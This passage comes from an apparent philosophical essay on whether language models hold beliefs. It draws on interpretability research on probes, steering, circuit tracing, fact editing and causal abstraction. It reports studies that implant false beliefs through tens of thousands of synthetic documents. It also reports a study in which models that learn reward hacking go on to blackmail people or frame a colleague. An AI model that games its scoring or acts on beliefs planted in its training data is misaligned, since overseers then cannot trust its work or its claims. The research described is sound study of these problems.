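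Li and colleagues then edited the inner board. They chose a square, adjusted the activations until the probe classified its disc as the other colour, and let the model continue. Suppose it is Black's turn and a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the experimenter changes the white disc to black on the inner board, the move no longer traps anything in that row. A model that relies on its inner board should then stop predicting the move, unless the move traps a disc in another line.

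The model's predictions did change in this way. Across a thousand tests, it averaged about 0.1 errors in predicting the legal moves on the edited board, compared with about 2.7 without the edits. The edits worked equally well for positions that no list of legal moves can produce, which is good evidence that the model was not just matching the list of moves to similar lists from its training. After an edit, the model also represents the actual game falsely, so the state meets Harding's requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent.

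Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the model codes discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. This explained why linear probes for colour had done badly. If the activations have a value of 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black disc has the value 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so no fixed cut-off can identify its colour. With the new labels, linear probes worked very well, and the researchers could change a disc's owner in the model's representation just by adding a vector to the activations.

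This discovery strengthened the case that the model represents the board, because the code turned out to be simple. It also revealed an error in the original description that the successful edits had not exposed. The model encodes each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, and the flexible probes had evidently combined this with information about whose turn it was to recover the disc's color. Changing "black" to "white" has the same effect on the next move as changing "mine" to "yours", so an intervention can succeed even when the experimenter has the content slightly wrong.

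In 2024 a team that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager studied how the model computes who owns each disc. Much of the computation seemed to rely on many narrow rules rather than a general procedure for trapping discs. For example, one rule might mark a particular disc as having changed hands if a player has just moved to a certain square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Some people take this as evidence that the model has no real understanding of the game.

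The model could use narrow rules and still represent the board, since what a state represents is a separate question from how the system arrives at it. A person who learnt the multiplication tables by rote can still believe that seven eights are fifty-six. Narrow rules would be a more serious problem if each went straight from a pattern of moves to a prediction, as the entries in Block's table machine go straight from a conversation to a reply. But Li's edits suggest that the rules contribute to a shared representation of the board, which the model then uses to choose moves. The narrow rules do count against attributing to the model the general belief that trapped discs change hands. Like the chess program that brought its queen out early, the model may behave as if it followed a general rule without any state that represents that rule.

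### Steering towards truth

Marks and Tegmark gave a model a list of statements labelled true or false, followed by a new statement for it to label. Adding a truth direction to the activations for a false statement made the model more likely to label it true, and subtracting it from those for a true statement had the opposite effect. Directions found by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones usually had larger effects than directions from standard classifiers, although both kinds classified statements about equally well. Many directions can separate true statements from false ones, but the model's later layers apparently depend on some more than others.

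In another 2023 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted the activations of a model called Alpaca while it wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite people to repeat popular misconceptions. The share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This is a large effect, and it changed the answers the model wrote, not just how it labeled statements. But a direction that made the model less likely to repeat popular opinions could have had the same effect on these questions, whether or not it represented truth.

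More recent results, such as Ying and colleagues' small and mixed effects, are less encouraging. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers steered a model along a direction for whether something is factual. This made the model more likely to answer yes to every question in a short prompt, and it had much the same effect in the middle of a long conversation about consciousness. But steering after a conversation about chakras, the centres of energy in some Indian traditions, had the opposite effect to steering without that conversation. A direction that represents truth in one context may therefore not represent it in another, and neither the probe's accuracy nor a successful intervention in the first context would reveal this.

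If steering makes a model answer yes to every question, the model may be treating each claim as true, or it may just be more inclined to say yes. To find out which, researchers could steer the model while it considers the claim that Lyon is the capital of France, then ask it to plan a visit to the French parliament. If it sends the visitor to Lyon, the steering has affected something much like a belief. If it says yes to the claim but still sends the visitor to Paris, the steering has probably affected only its willingness to agree.

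### Planned rhymes and unspoken spiders

Other researchers have followed individual concepts through a model, rather than looking for a truth direction meant to work for any statement. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method called circuit tracing. They trained a second network to approximate the model with features that are easier to interpret, and used it to graph how these features influenced one another on a given prompt. Then they tested the graph by changing the same features in the original model.

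When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph of its computation showed steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. In another test, the model had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its next line ended in "rabbit", and features for that word were active before it began writing the line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The method relies on a second network that only approximates the model, and the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

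The most extensive study of this kind from 2026 is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which used newer Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction in the model's activations that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to say that word later. They could then swap two words in the activations. If the activations measured 3 along the direction for "spider" and 0.2 along the direction for "ant", the swap would change those values to 0.2 and 3 and leave the rest of the activations unchanged.

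The researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answered 8, and its middle layers contained a representation of "spider", although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced that representation with one of "ant", the answer changed to 6. They also repeated the rhyming test. After a line ending in "night", the model wrote one that ended in "coming fight". When they swapped the planned "fight" for "light", the new line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned ending had influenced the wording that led up to it.

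Across 50 questions with an unspoken step, the swap made the appropriate new answer the model's first choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is a fairly demanding standard, because the model could have given many other answers. The researchers also considered whether the direction for "spider" might already contain a little of the answer "8", in which case the swap might have changed the answer directly. They found that swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore seems to have used the idea of a spider before it worked out the number of legs.

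The same study gives a real example of a probe that finds more than the model uses. The researchers trained ordinary probes for the unspoken concepts and split each probe's direction into two parts. The first part, a combination of the word directions, accounted for only 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When the researchers held the relevant word directions at their normal values, swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended 6% of the time. In the worked example, raising the second activation from 1 to 1.8 also lowered the probe's score but did not affect the layer that read only the first activation.

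### Paris against New York

Most of these studies describe what they find as concepts or features, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call their states beliefs. They gave models a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, followed by a question about it. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. At each step, the researchers took the activations, inserted them into an unrelated prompt that began "Sure, I'll tell you about", and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. They call the share of layers and positions that produced a given answer its belief dominance. If 60 out of 100 produced "Paris" and 20 produced "New York", Paris would lead by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

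The measure responded to evidence much as one would expect of beliefs. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the median difference was 0.45 in favour of the correct answer when the prompt contained no false claim and −0.35 when it asserted one. Mentioning the wrong answer without asserting the false claim, as in "New York is a city", lowered the difference only to 0.34. The models also moved further towards a false claim when the prompt attributed it to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous Reddit post.

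The researchers took a state that encoded the answer a model had not chosen and added it repeatedly while the model reasoned. They report success rates of 66.7% to 85.4%, depending on the model, the task and which answer they strengthened. However, they counted a trial as a success if the gap between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction at all. If Paris led New York by 4 points before the intervention and by 3.9 points after it, the trial would count even though the model still answered "Paris". Chance on this measure is 50%. The intervention could also change the final answer when the written reasoning was held fixed, and adding noise or an unrelated state had no similar effect. Together, these results are good evidence that the states have causal powers, but the success rates are a poor measure of how strong the effect is.

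The case for calling them beliefs is weaker. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that guides the model's response, and say the model need not hold it to be true. A state that produces the words "New York" might represent that New York is the capital, that the user said so, or that the user was wrong. Averaging over all of the model's reasoning reduces the influence of passing mentions, but the concept of New York still cannot be true or false. These states therefore seem to meet Fodor's condition that beliefs have effects, but not his condition that they be semantically evaluable. The spider experiment has the same problem. A belief that explained the answer about legs would have the content that the animal in question is a spider, but the experiment identified only a representation of the concept "spider".

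### States the model never enters

An intervention may also work for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Suppose a layer has two activations whose natural values always lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are natural. But if an experimenter combines the first number of (0.9, 0) with the second number of (0, 0.9), she gets (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from (0, 0) and so outside the natural range. The paper proves that patching enough pairs in this way will eventually produce such a point.

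An intervention can put a model's activations into an unusual state, and the model might then produce the expected answer by a route it never uses on real text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by adding units that provided such routes to four language models. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The added units did nothing on the ordinary test sentences and became active only when an intervention produced unusual activations. By switching the units off, the researchers could tell whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

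Distributed alignment search, a popular method, trains a direction in activation space until swapping the activations along it has the desired effect. When Liu and Chen ran it on models with added routes that were visible in individual units, those routes were mainly responsible for 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task. Two common measures of how unusual the edited activations are did worse than guessing at detecting the misleading edits on this task, because those edits tended to look more natural than the others. Holding later units within their normal range and checking how much of the effect remained worked better.

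Nobody adds such routes to the models people use. In unmodified versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% in one test of verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, where they had barred the search from using the directions that carried the real signal. So the danger seems small for straightforward interventions and larger for an automated search that has to find a way to produce a result. Their check can also miss a route if each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

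### Mappings that fit any network

Researchers often want to test a whole explanation of how a model reaches an answer, not just the role of one state. In causal abstraction, they write down a simple algorithm and check whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. For example, a model should continue the text "Ann and Bob were at the bakery. Bob handed the bread to" with "Ann". According to one simple algorithm, the model works out whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second person named, then gives the other name. To test this, an experimenter runs the model on a similar text in which Ann hands over the bread. She takes the activations that supposedly record whether the first or the second person named begins the second sentence, and copies them into the original run. If the model uses this algorithm,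 it should now answer "Bob".

She first has to find those activations, which usually means training a mapping between activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The proof makes further assumptions, such as that no layer loses information about the input, but these seem reasonable for language models.

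Their experiments went further than the proof. With a flexible enough mapping, the simple algorithm for names perfectly fitted language models with random weights, which had not learnt anything. It also fitted small models that never learn the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only in a fully trained model.

This revives a problem from the 1980s and 1990s, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition of computation, almost any physical object implements almost any program. Searle's example was the wall behind his desk. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), philosophers generally expected stricter conditions to solve the problem, such as requiring the right causal connections between states. Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that causal conditions are not enough unless one also limits the mapping.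 This is a serious problem for a realist, because if a clever enough mapping can find the belief that Paris is the capital of France in a network of random numbers, the belief comes from the mapping rather than the network.

The simplest reply is to allow only linear mappings, which at least distinguish trained models from untrained ones. But nobody has shown that models must store everything linearly, and there is evidence that they store some things nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the perfect mapping from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. But their flexible mappings did work on new examples of the same task. A stricter test would be to find a mapping on one task and use it unchanged on another. A mapping that worked only because of oddities in a quiz about capitals would be unlikely to work for planning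 a journey.

Experimenters can also run the same analysis on a network with random weights to see whether it finds anything. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to a well-known study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard statistical methods of the time found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues warn that even causal methods can yield plausible explanations of random networks, and recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives.

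### From the vehicle to its content

Even a flawless intervention changes only the vehicle, the internal state that carries the meaning, and an effect of the vehicle need not be an effect of its meaning. In Dretske's example, a soprano's singing shatters glass because of its acoustic properties, whatever the words mean. Similarly, changing a state that means "spider" changes the model's answer because the later layers compute with different numbers.

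The worked example shows that the vehicle's effects can fail to match its supposed content. Moving h from (2, 1) to (2.4, 1.8) leaves the probe's score at 1.0 but raises the value that the layer reads along (1, 0) from 2.0 to 2.4. The layer reacts to this change, which the probe does not register, as well as to the change that the probe registered as a loss of truth. It therefore responds to something that overlaps with what the probe measures, which might be truth, popularity or whether the user wants to hear yes.

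Making the same change in many different tasks can help narrow down a state's causal role by showing whether all the effects fit its content. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment that swapped the direction for France with the one for China in prompts about capitals, languages and continents. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. A state that only made the model say "Paris" would not have changed the other two answers, and an accidental route through the network would be unlikely to get all three right. But in 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 produced the right new answer as the model's first choice, or 101 at double the strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

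The most revealing experiment in that study used short passages in one language, such as Spanish. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations. When they asked which language the passage was in, its answer changed to French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when the passage contained a French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap almost always changed the answers to the questions and hardly ever affected the other two tasks, even though the word "Spanish" was equally readable in all these tasks.

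The swap changes the model's answers to the questions, but the model plainly has some other state or process that keeps its writing in Spanish, which the swap does not affect. Similarly, a typist may be unable to say where the letter R is on the keyboard and still hit it every time. For a realist, the swapped state is the better candidate for a belief because it affects several different inferences, but it does not control everything that a belief about the passage's language normally would. Both tests are needed to see this, since someone who tested only the continuation would have concluded that the state was idle, and someone who tested only the questions might have called it the model's belief about the language.

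Even if a state's effects fit a content in many tasks, that is not enough to meet Dretske's requirement, which concerns how the state came to have those effects. Intervening on a trained model can show what the state does now, but not why training gave it those effects.

### When nobody has the whole mechanism

Researchers once hoped to avoid many of these problems by working out a model's mechanisms completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from this goal. A complete account had proven difficult, and the team now focuses more on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The change is partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes tools that inspect activations directly more urgent, even if they are incomplete. Google DeepMind's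 team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers think. He attributes the famously confusing neurons in an early image model largely to fixable design flaws, and reports that ordinary improvements to the design made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He presents this view as a working hypothesis. It would help a great deal if it held for language models, although knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to establish what the model believes.

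The lack of a complete account of how a model works matters less for attributing a belief than for denying one. The Spanish experiment showed that a particular state controls the model's answers about a passage, without anyone having to understand the rest of the network. Showing that a model has no state representing that Paris is the capital of France, or that nothing else could produce the same answer, would require searching much more of the network. Even in the Spanish experiment, the swap did not reveal what kept the model writing in Spanish.

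## What editing a model's facts shows about separate beliefs

Commonsense psychology assumes that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) illustrates this with Henry, who hides his car keys in the refrigerator, takes a nap and wakes up having forgotten only where they are. Henry couldn't have believed that the keys were in the refrigerator without knowing a good deal about keys and refrigerators. But once he has that background, he can gain or lose this one belief while the rest stay as they are.

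Commonsense psychology also assumes that when either of two beliefs could have produced a result, it may be that only one of them did. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from the fact about the hotel, the fact about the train or both, and we normally assume that one of these answers is right. Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the assumptions that beliefs are separate states, that they have content, and that they cause other beliefs and actions.

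They argued that some neural networks contain no such states. They concluded that if human minds work like those networks, there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. They took no position on whether human minds do work that way. The argument is less hypothetical for language models, which are neural networks.

### Sixteen facts in 73 numbers

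Ramsey and colleagues trained a tiny network to classify sixteen statements as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Cats have fins" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 connection weights and five biases, the constants added at the hidden and output units. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training data, so it had done more than store a list.

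Many of the 73 numbers contributed to every judgement, and each affected the judgement of many statements. Ramsey and colleagues therefore thought it made no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part in its judgement of "Dogs have paws". They then trained a second network on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added fact.

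Critics replied that the facts might be separate in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could delete that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they saw no reason to expect one.

Other critics identified a belief with the pattern of activity that a statement produces in the hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answered that such a pattern is too short-lived to be a standing belief, such as most people's belief that kangaroos are marsupials. The critics could say instead that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. But all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so it is hard to see how one could be active while another was idle, as can happen with Clouseau's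 beliefs. Some philosophers deny that commonsense psychology implies anything about how the brain stores information. That reply does not much help realists, because they make claims about internal states.

The argument seems weaker for language models than for the tiny network. Four hidden units can hold only one pattern at a time, but a language model has thousands of activations for each token. Researchers can replace its representation of a spider with one of an ant and leave the rest alone. If a model read about the butler, an experimenter could suppress its representation of the closed hotel and see whether it still concluded that he was lying. Comparing two separately trained networks also proves less than it seems to, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same facts. A better test is to change one fact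 in a single network and see what else changes.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Kevin Meng and colleagues published the best-known early attempt in 2022. They had a version of GPT-2 complete sentences like "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then added random noise to the embeddings of the name (here, "Eiffel Tower") so that the model no longer predicted the right word. They ran the model again with the same noise but restored the original activations at one layer and one token, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name was especially effective. They concluded that the small networks within those layers retrieve facts about the thing named.

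To change a fact, they treated one of those networks as a lookup table. Its weights W turn a key k, the activations that "Eiffel Tower" produces, into a value Wk that leads to "Paris". If v* is a value that leads to "Rome", the edit, slightly simplified, is:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new weights turn k into exactly v*. They also change the output for any other key in proportion to its overlap with k. If k is (1, 0), the output for the key (0.1, 1) changes by a tenth as much, and the output for (0, 1) doesn't change. After the edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome even when the researchers reworded the prompt, and most of its other answers stayed the same. This looked like the kind of separate change that Ramsey and colleagues thought such networks could not support.

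In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a model also changed the facts that followed from it. For example, a model edited to say that a man has another son should also say that the man's daughter has another brother. The editing methods often failed such tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. One possible reason is that the formula attaches the new location to the key for "Eiffel Tower", and a question about which landmarks a visitor to Rome can see need not produce that key.

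Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that Meng's tracing method, which identifies where a model appears to store a fact, hardly predicted which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. An edit can evidently override a fact anywhere in the processing between question and answer. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model had stored the original fact separately, since the edit may only have added a new, stronger association.

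### Cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared a later method based on Meng's with a much less targeted one called synthetic document finetuning. For the latter, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim was true, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F and not 350°F. A language model used this description to write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false claims, one at a time, and also tried asserting each claim in the prompt.

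They tested what they called depth of belief in three ways. One test was whether the model used the false claim in tasks that didn't mention it. They asked the cake model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The trained and prompted models usually reasoned in line with the false claim, while the surgically edited ones mostly did not. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

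These scores need some caution because they cover only answers that clearly fitted either the false claim or the truth. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers left out the unclear ones. If 30 answers out of 100 fitted the false claim, 10 fitted the truth and 60 were unclear, the score would be 75%.

When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description of a claim, it did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at using the claim in distant inferences. So a model can learn to state a fact without learning to reason from it, and testing only direct questions would have missed this.

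The second test was whether the models still asserted the false claims when challenged. In August 2022 Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. One of the false claims was that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers told the models that their training had included something false and to answer from common sense. The model trained on documents still replied that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models replied that it had failed. Trained models also kept asserting most claims through four rounds of argument with another model, and often argued back. In a separate test with a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference, and the model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through in 10% of cases or fewer.

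Slocum and colleagues tested whether the trained models were only pretending to believe the false claims. They told a model without this training to pretend that a claim was true, then put both models in situations where a wrong answer would do real harm. For moderately plausible claims, the model told to pretend abandoned the falsehood far more often than the trained one. This is fairly good evidence that training on documents produces something closer to belief than to pretence, although a model might keep up a pretence even in such situations.

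### Which claims did not take

The third test used truth probes. Those trained on general knowledge rated most implanted claims as true and the real facts as false. However, they did much the same for claims that appeared only in the prompt, even though the models readily dropped those claims when challenged. The probes may therefore have detected what was true according to the prompt rather than what the models believed.

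Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter model and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the last one. If even such a probe takes a false claim for a true one, no simple direction seems to mark that claim as false. The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with:

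| Kind of false claim | Example | Survived challenges | Fooled the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Mostly | All |
| Event shortly before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf | Mostly | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | None |
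| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | None |

A probe can detect a claim even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have responded to this difference. It also responded to features for hypothetical scenarios. This is more worrying, because a model that represents the methane claim as hypothetical may be supposing it rather than believing it.

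The probability that the original model gave to a false claim, when it had to choose between that claim and the truth, was a good predictor of how successfully the claim could be implanted. It accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in most of the tests. This is roughly what one would expect of beliefs. Someone who reads in a newspaper that a golfer turned down a contract will probably believe it. She would be less likely to believe a report in the same newspaper that physicists were wrong about gravity, because it would conflict with what she already believes about planets, tides and satellites.

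The models were much less like people in how they treated sources. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document, stating that someone had inserted it into the training data to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in the blatant falsehoods but made little or no difference to the others, even though the models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked. Attributing the claims to famous institutions made no difference either. People sometimes absorb claims they know to be unreliable, but someone who believed nearly everything in a pamphlet labelled "false" would be very unusual. (Training the model in chats to pretend that a claim was true did prevent it from believing the claim afterwards.)

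This complicates the case that the models satisfy Fodor's third condition, that beliefs largely obey the generalisations of commonsense psychology. The implanted states seem to guide inference much as beliefs do, but the models acquire them largely regardless of the quality of the evidence. A defender can reply that training does not involve weighing evidence, because it is more like changing a person's brain than giving her something to read. Models do respond to evidence in a prompt. In one test, belief in the implanted claims dropped sharply after a web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search that returned a false account swayed the original model about as strongly, so the models responded to evidence but were not very discriminating about it.

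### One fact at a time

After training, a model has one new belief about cakes or Kansas, and most of its other opinions seem unchanged. Slocum and colleagues could implant some claims with rank-one updates, which add to each weight matrix only a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, as in Meng's formula. Such an update can still alter every number in the matrix, so it shows that a very simple change is enough to add a belief, but not that the belief occupies weights of its own. By the standard of the word processor example, the belief could still count as separate, provided that someone could remove it without disturbing the others.

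One model learnt that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had impressive trial results. In early versions of the method, models like this would bring up their implanted topic even when a user asked about something only distantly related. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data helped. So did starting each document about the topic with a special tag that the model did not have to predict, which taught it to raise the topic mainly after the tag.

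Models also learn much more slowly than Henry, who needs to be told only once. The implanted claims typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. A prompt works at once, but its effects collapsed under challenge. Ramsey's critics complained that networks, unlike people, need extensive retraining to learn one new fact, and this is still partly true for lasting beliefs.

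Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a case in which an implanted belief passed similar tests of depth but left an older association intact. The case concerned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model might make a program quit before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as blackmailing people or framing a colleague. Describing the hacking as acceptable in the training prompt largely prevents this, presumably because the model no longer associates hacking with bad behaviour.

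Jose and Stastny tried to put the same idea into the model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea in related tasks, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks. But after it learnt to hack in training, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its average misalignment score over ten measures ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Documents could create a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical opinions, that steered what the model later learnt, but they failed to break the existing association between hacking and being bad.

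One interpretation is that the model acquired a belief about reward hacking without losing an older, conflicting one. Meng's edits may likewise have overridden the tower's old location without erasing it. But a realist should be cautious about these interpretations, because nothing in commonsense psychology implies that adjusting a system's weights will add or remove whole beliefs. The documents were also about what is acceptable, and accepting a rule may be different from believing a fact about ovens. The result does show that a model can pass tests of depth while something important remains unchanged, so an investigator can't infer from those tests alone that the old belief has gone.

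### Beliefs that never meet

People's beliefs don't always affect everything they should either. Ramsey and colleagues allow that someone can believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still look for them in the bedroom. In 1982 the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Different beliefs guided him in different situations, and he never used all three at once. Philosophers call such beliefs compartmentalized or fragmented.

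A model that fails to draw a consequence may still have the belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from not being the sort of thing to which standards of rationality apply. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is irrational, whereas a toaster is neither rational nor irrational. An inconsistent model could be irrational, or the standards could fail to apply to it, and counting its inconsistencies will not show which.

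Looking at where the consequences stop is more useful. If a model uses the higher baking temperature in recipes and oven software but not when estimating a maintenance budget, it fails more often as the number of inferential steps grows, as a person would. If it gives the new temperature when a sentence begins with "Cakes" and the old one when it begins with "The oven", its failures depend on wording, and it may have learnt only how certain sentences continue. Fodor's word "largely" allows for many failures over long inferences, but failures that depend on wording are better evidence that the state never had the content.

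Whether a language model can recall a fact does sometimes depend on the format or language. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) cites findings that leading models can recite many facts in a passage resembling Wikipedia but not when answering a question. Without extended reasoning, such models also consistently fail to recall facts in one language if those facts appear on Wikipedia only in another. A bilingual person may struggle for a word, but it would be strange for them to remember where their keys are in one language and not the other.

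Howe and Wingate reproduced the problem in small models by writing the same English text in up to eight codes that had no tokens in common. A model that used the fact that the codes were equivalent could have learnt everything once. But at one point they measured, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as much training with eight codes as with one to reach the same accuracy. Adding translations between the codes usually didn't help, although the models learnt to translate almost perfectly. The models were able to share what they learnt between codes, because they learnt as efficiently as with one code when the researchers gave matching tokens identical embeddings at the start.

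If a model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower separately for each language, changing it in English would not change it in French, and it would be misleading to say the model had one belief that it could express in both languages. Slocum, however, implanted false claims in the Llama model by training it on English documents only, and it was just as likely to rely on them when it answered in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. That model was about seventy times the size of the largest in Howe and Wingate's experiments, so the two results need not conflict.

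The gravity model seems closest to Lewis. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet it could recognise the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues asked models to criticise an answer based on a blatant falsehood and then answer the original question again, the models returned to the truth much more often. Lewis also changed his mind once he noticed the conflict, concluding that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest. He kept that correction, but a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. Unless someone stores the correction and gives it back to the model, the next user with a physics problem may well get the inverse cube law again.

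## What training history shows about content

Experimenters can find a state that controls a model's answers without knowing what the state represents. Suppose a language model enters a state when it reads "The capital of France is", and experimenters show that this state produces the answer "Paris" and also affects how the model plans a visit to the French parliament. The state has at least three possible contents: that Paris is the seat of the French government, that the word "Paris" comes next in strings like this one, or that people tend to write that Paris is the capital.

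If the French government moved to Lyon tonight, a state about the city of Paris would become false at once, while a state about the word "Paris" or about writers would stay true until people began to write differently. Only the state about the city matches what people normally mean when they say a model believes Paris is the capital.

The easiest possibility to test is that the state is about the word "Paris". Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that a language model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. If the Paris state also occurs when a text describes the French city without naming it, or names it in Japanese, but not when a text is about Paris, Texas, then it doesn't simply follow the word. It is much harder to tell whether the state is about the city or about what people tend to write, because most of what they write about the capital of France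 is true.

### Horses, and cows on dark nights

Causal theories of content start from the idea that a state means whatever causes it. Suppose a state in Ann's brain occurs whenever she sees a horse or sees a cow on a dark night. On the simplest causal theory, the state means "horse or cow on a dark night", so Ann is not mistaken when she sees the cow. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports that no solution has won general agreement.

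Fodor's own solution was that the link between cows and the state depends on the link between horses and the state. Cows cause Ann's state only because she mistakes them for horses. If horses stopped causing it, cows would stop too. But if cows stopped causing it, perhaps because Ann bought better glasses, horses would still do so. On this theory, a state S means *horse* if it meets three conditions:

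1. It is a law that horses cause S.
2. Anything else that causes S does so only because horses do, and horses' causing S does not depend on these other causes in the same way.
3. This dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how the links arose.

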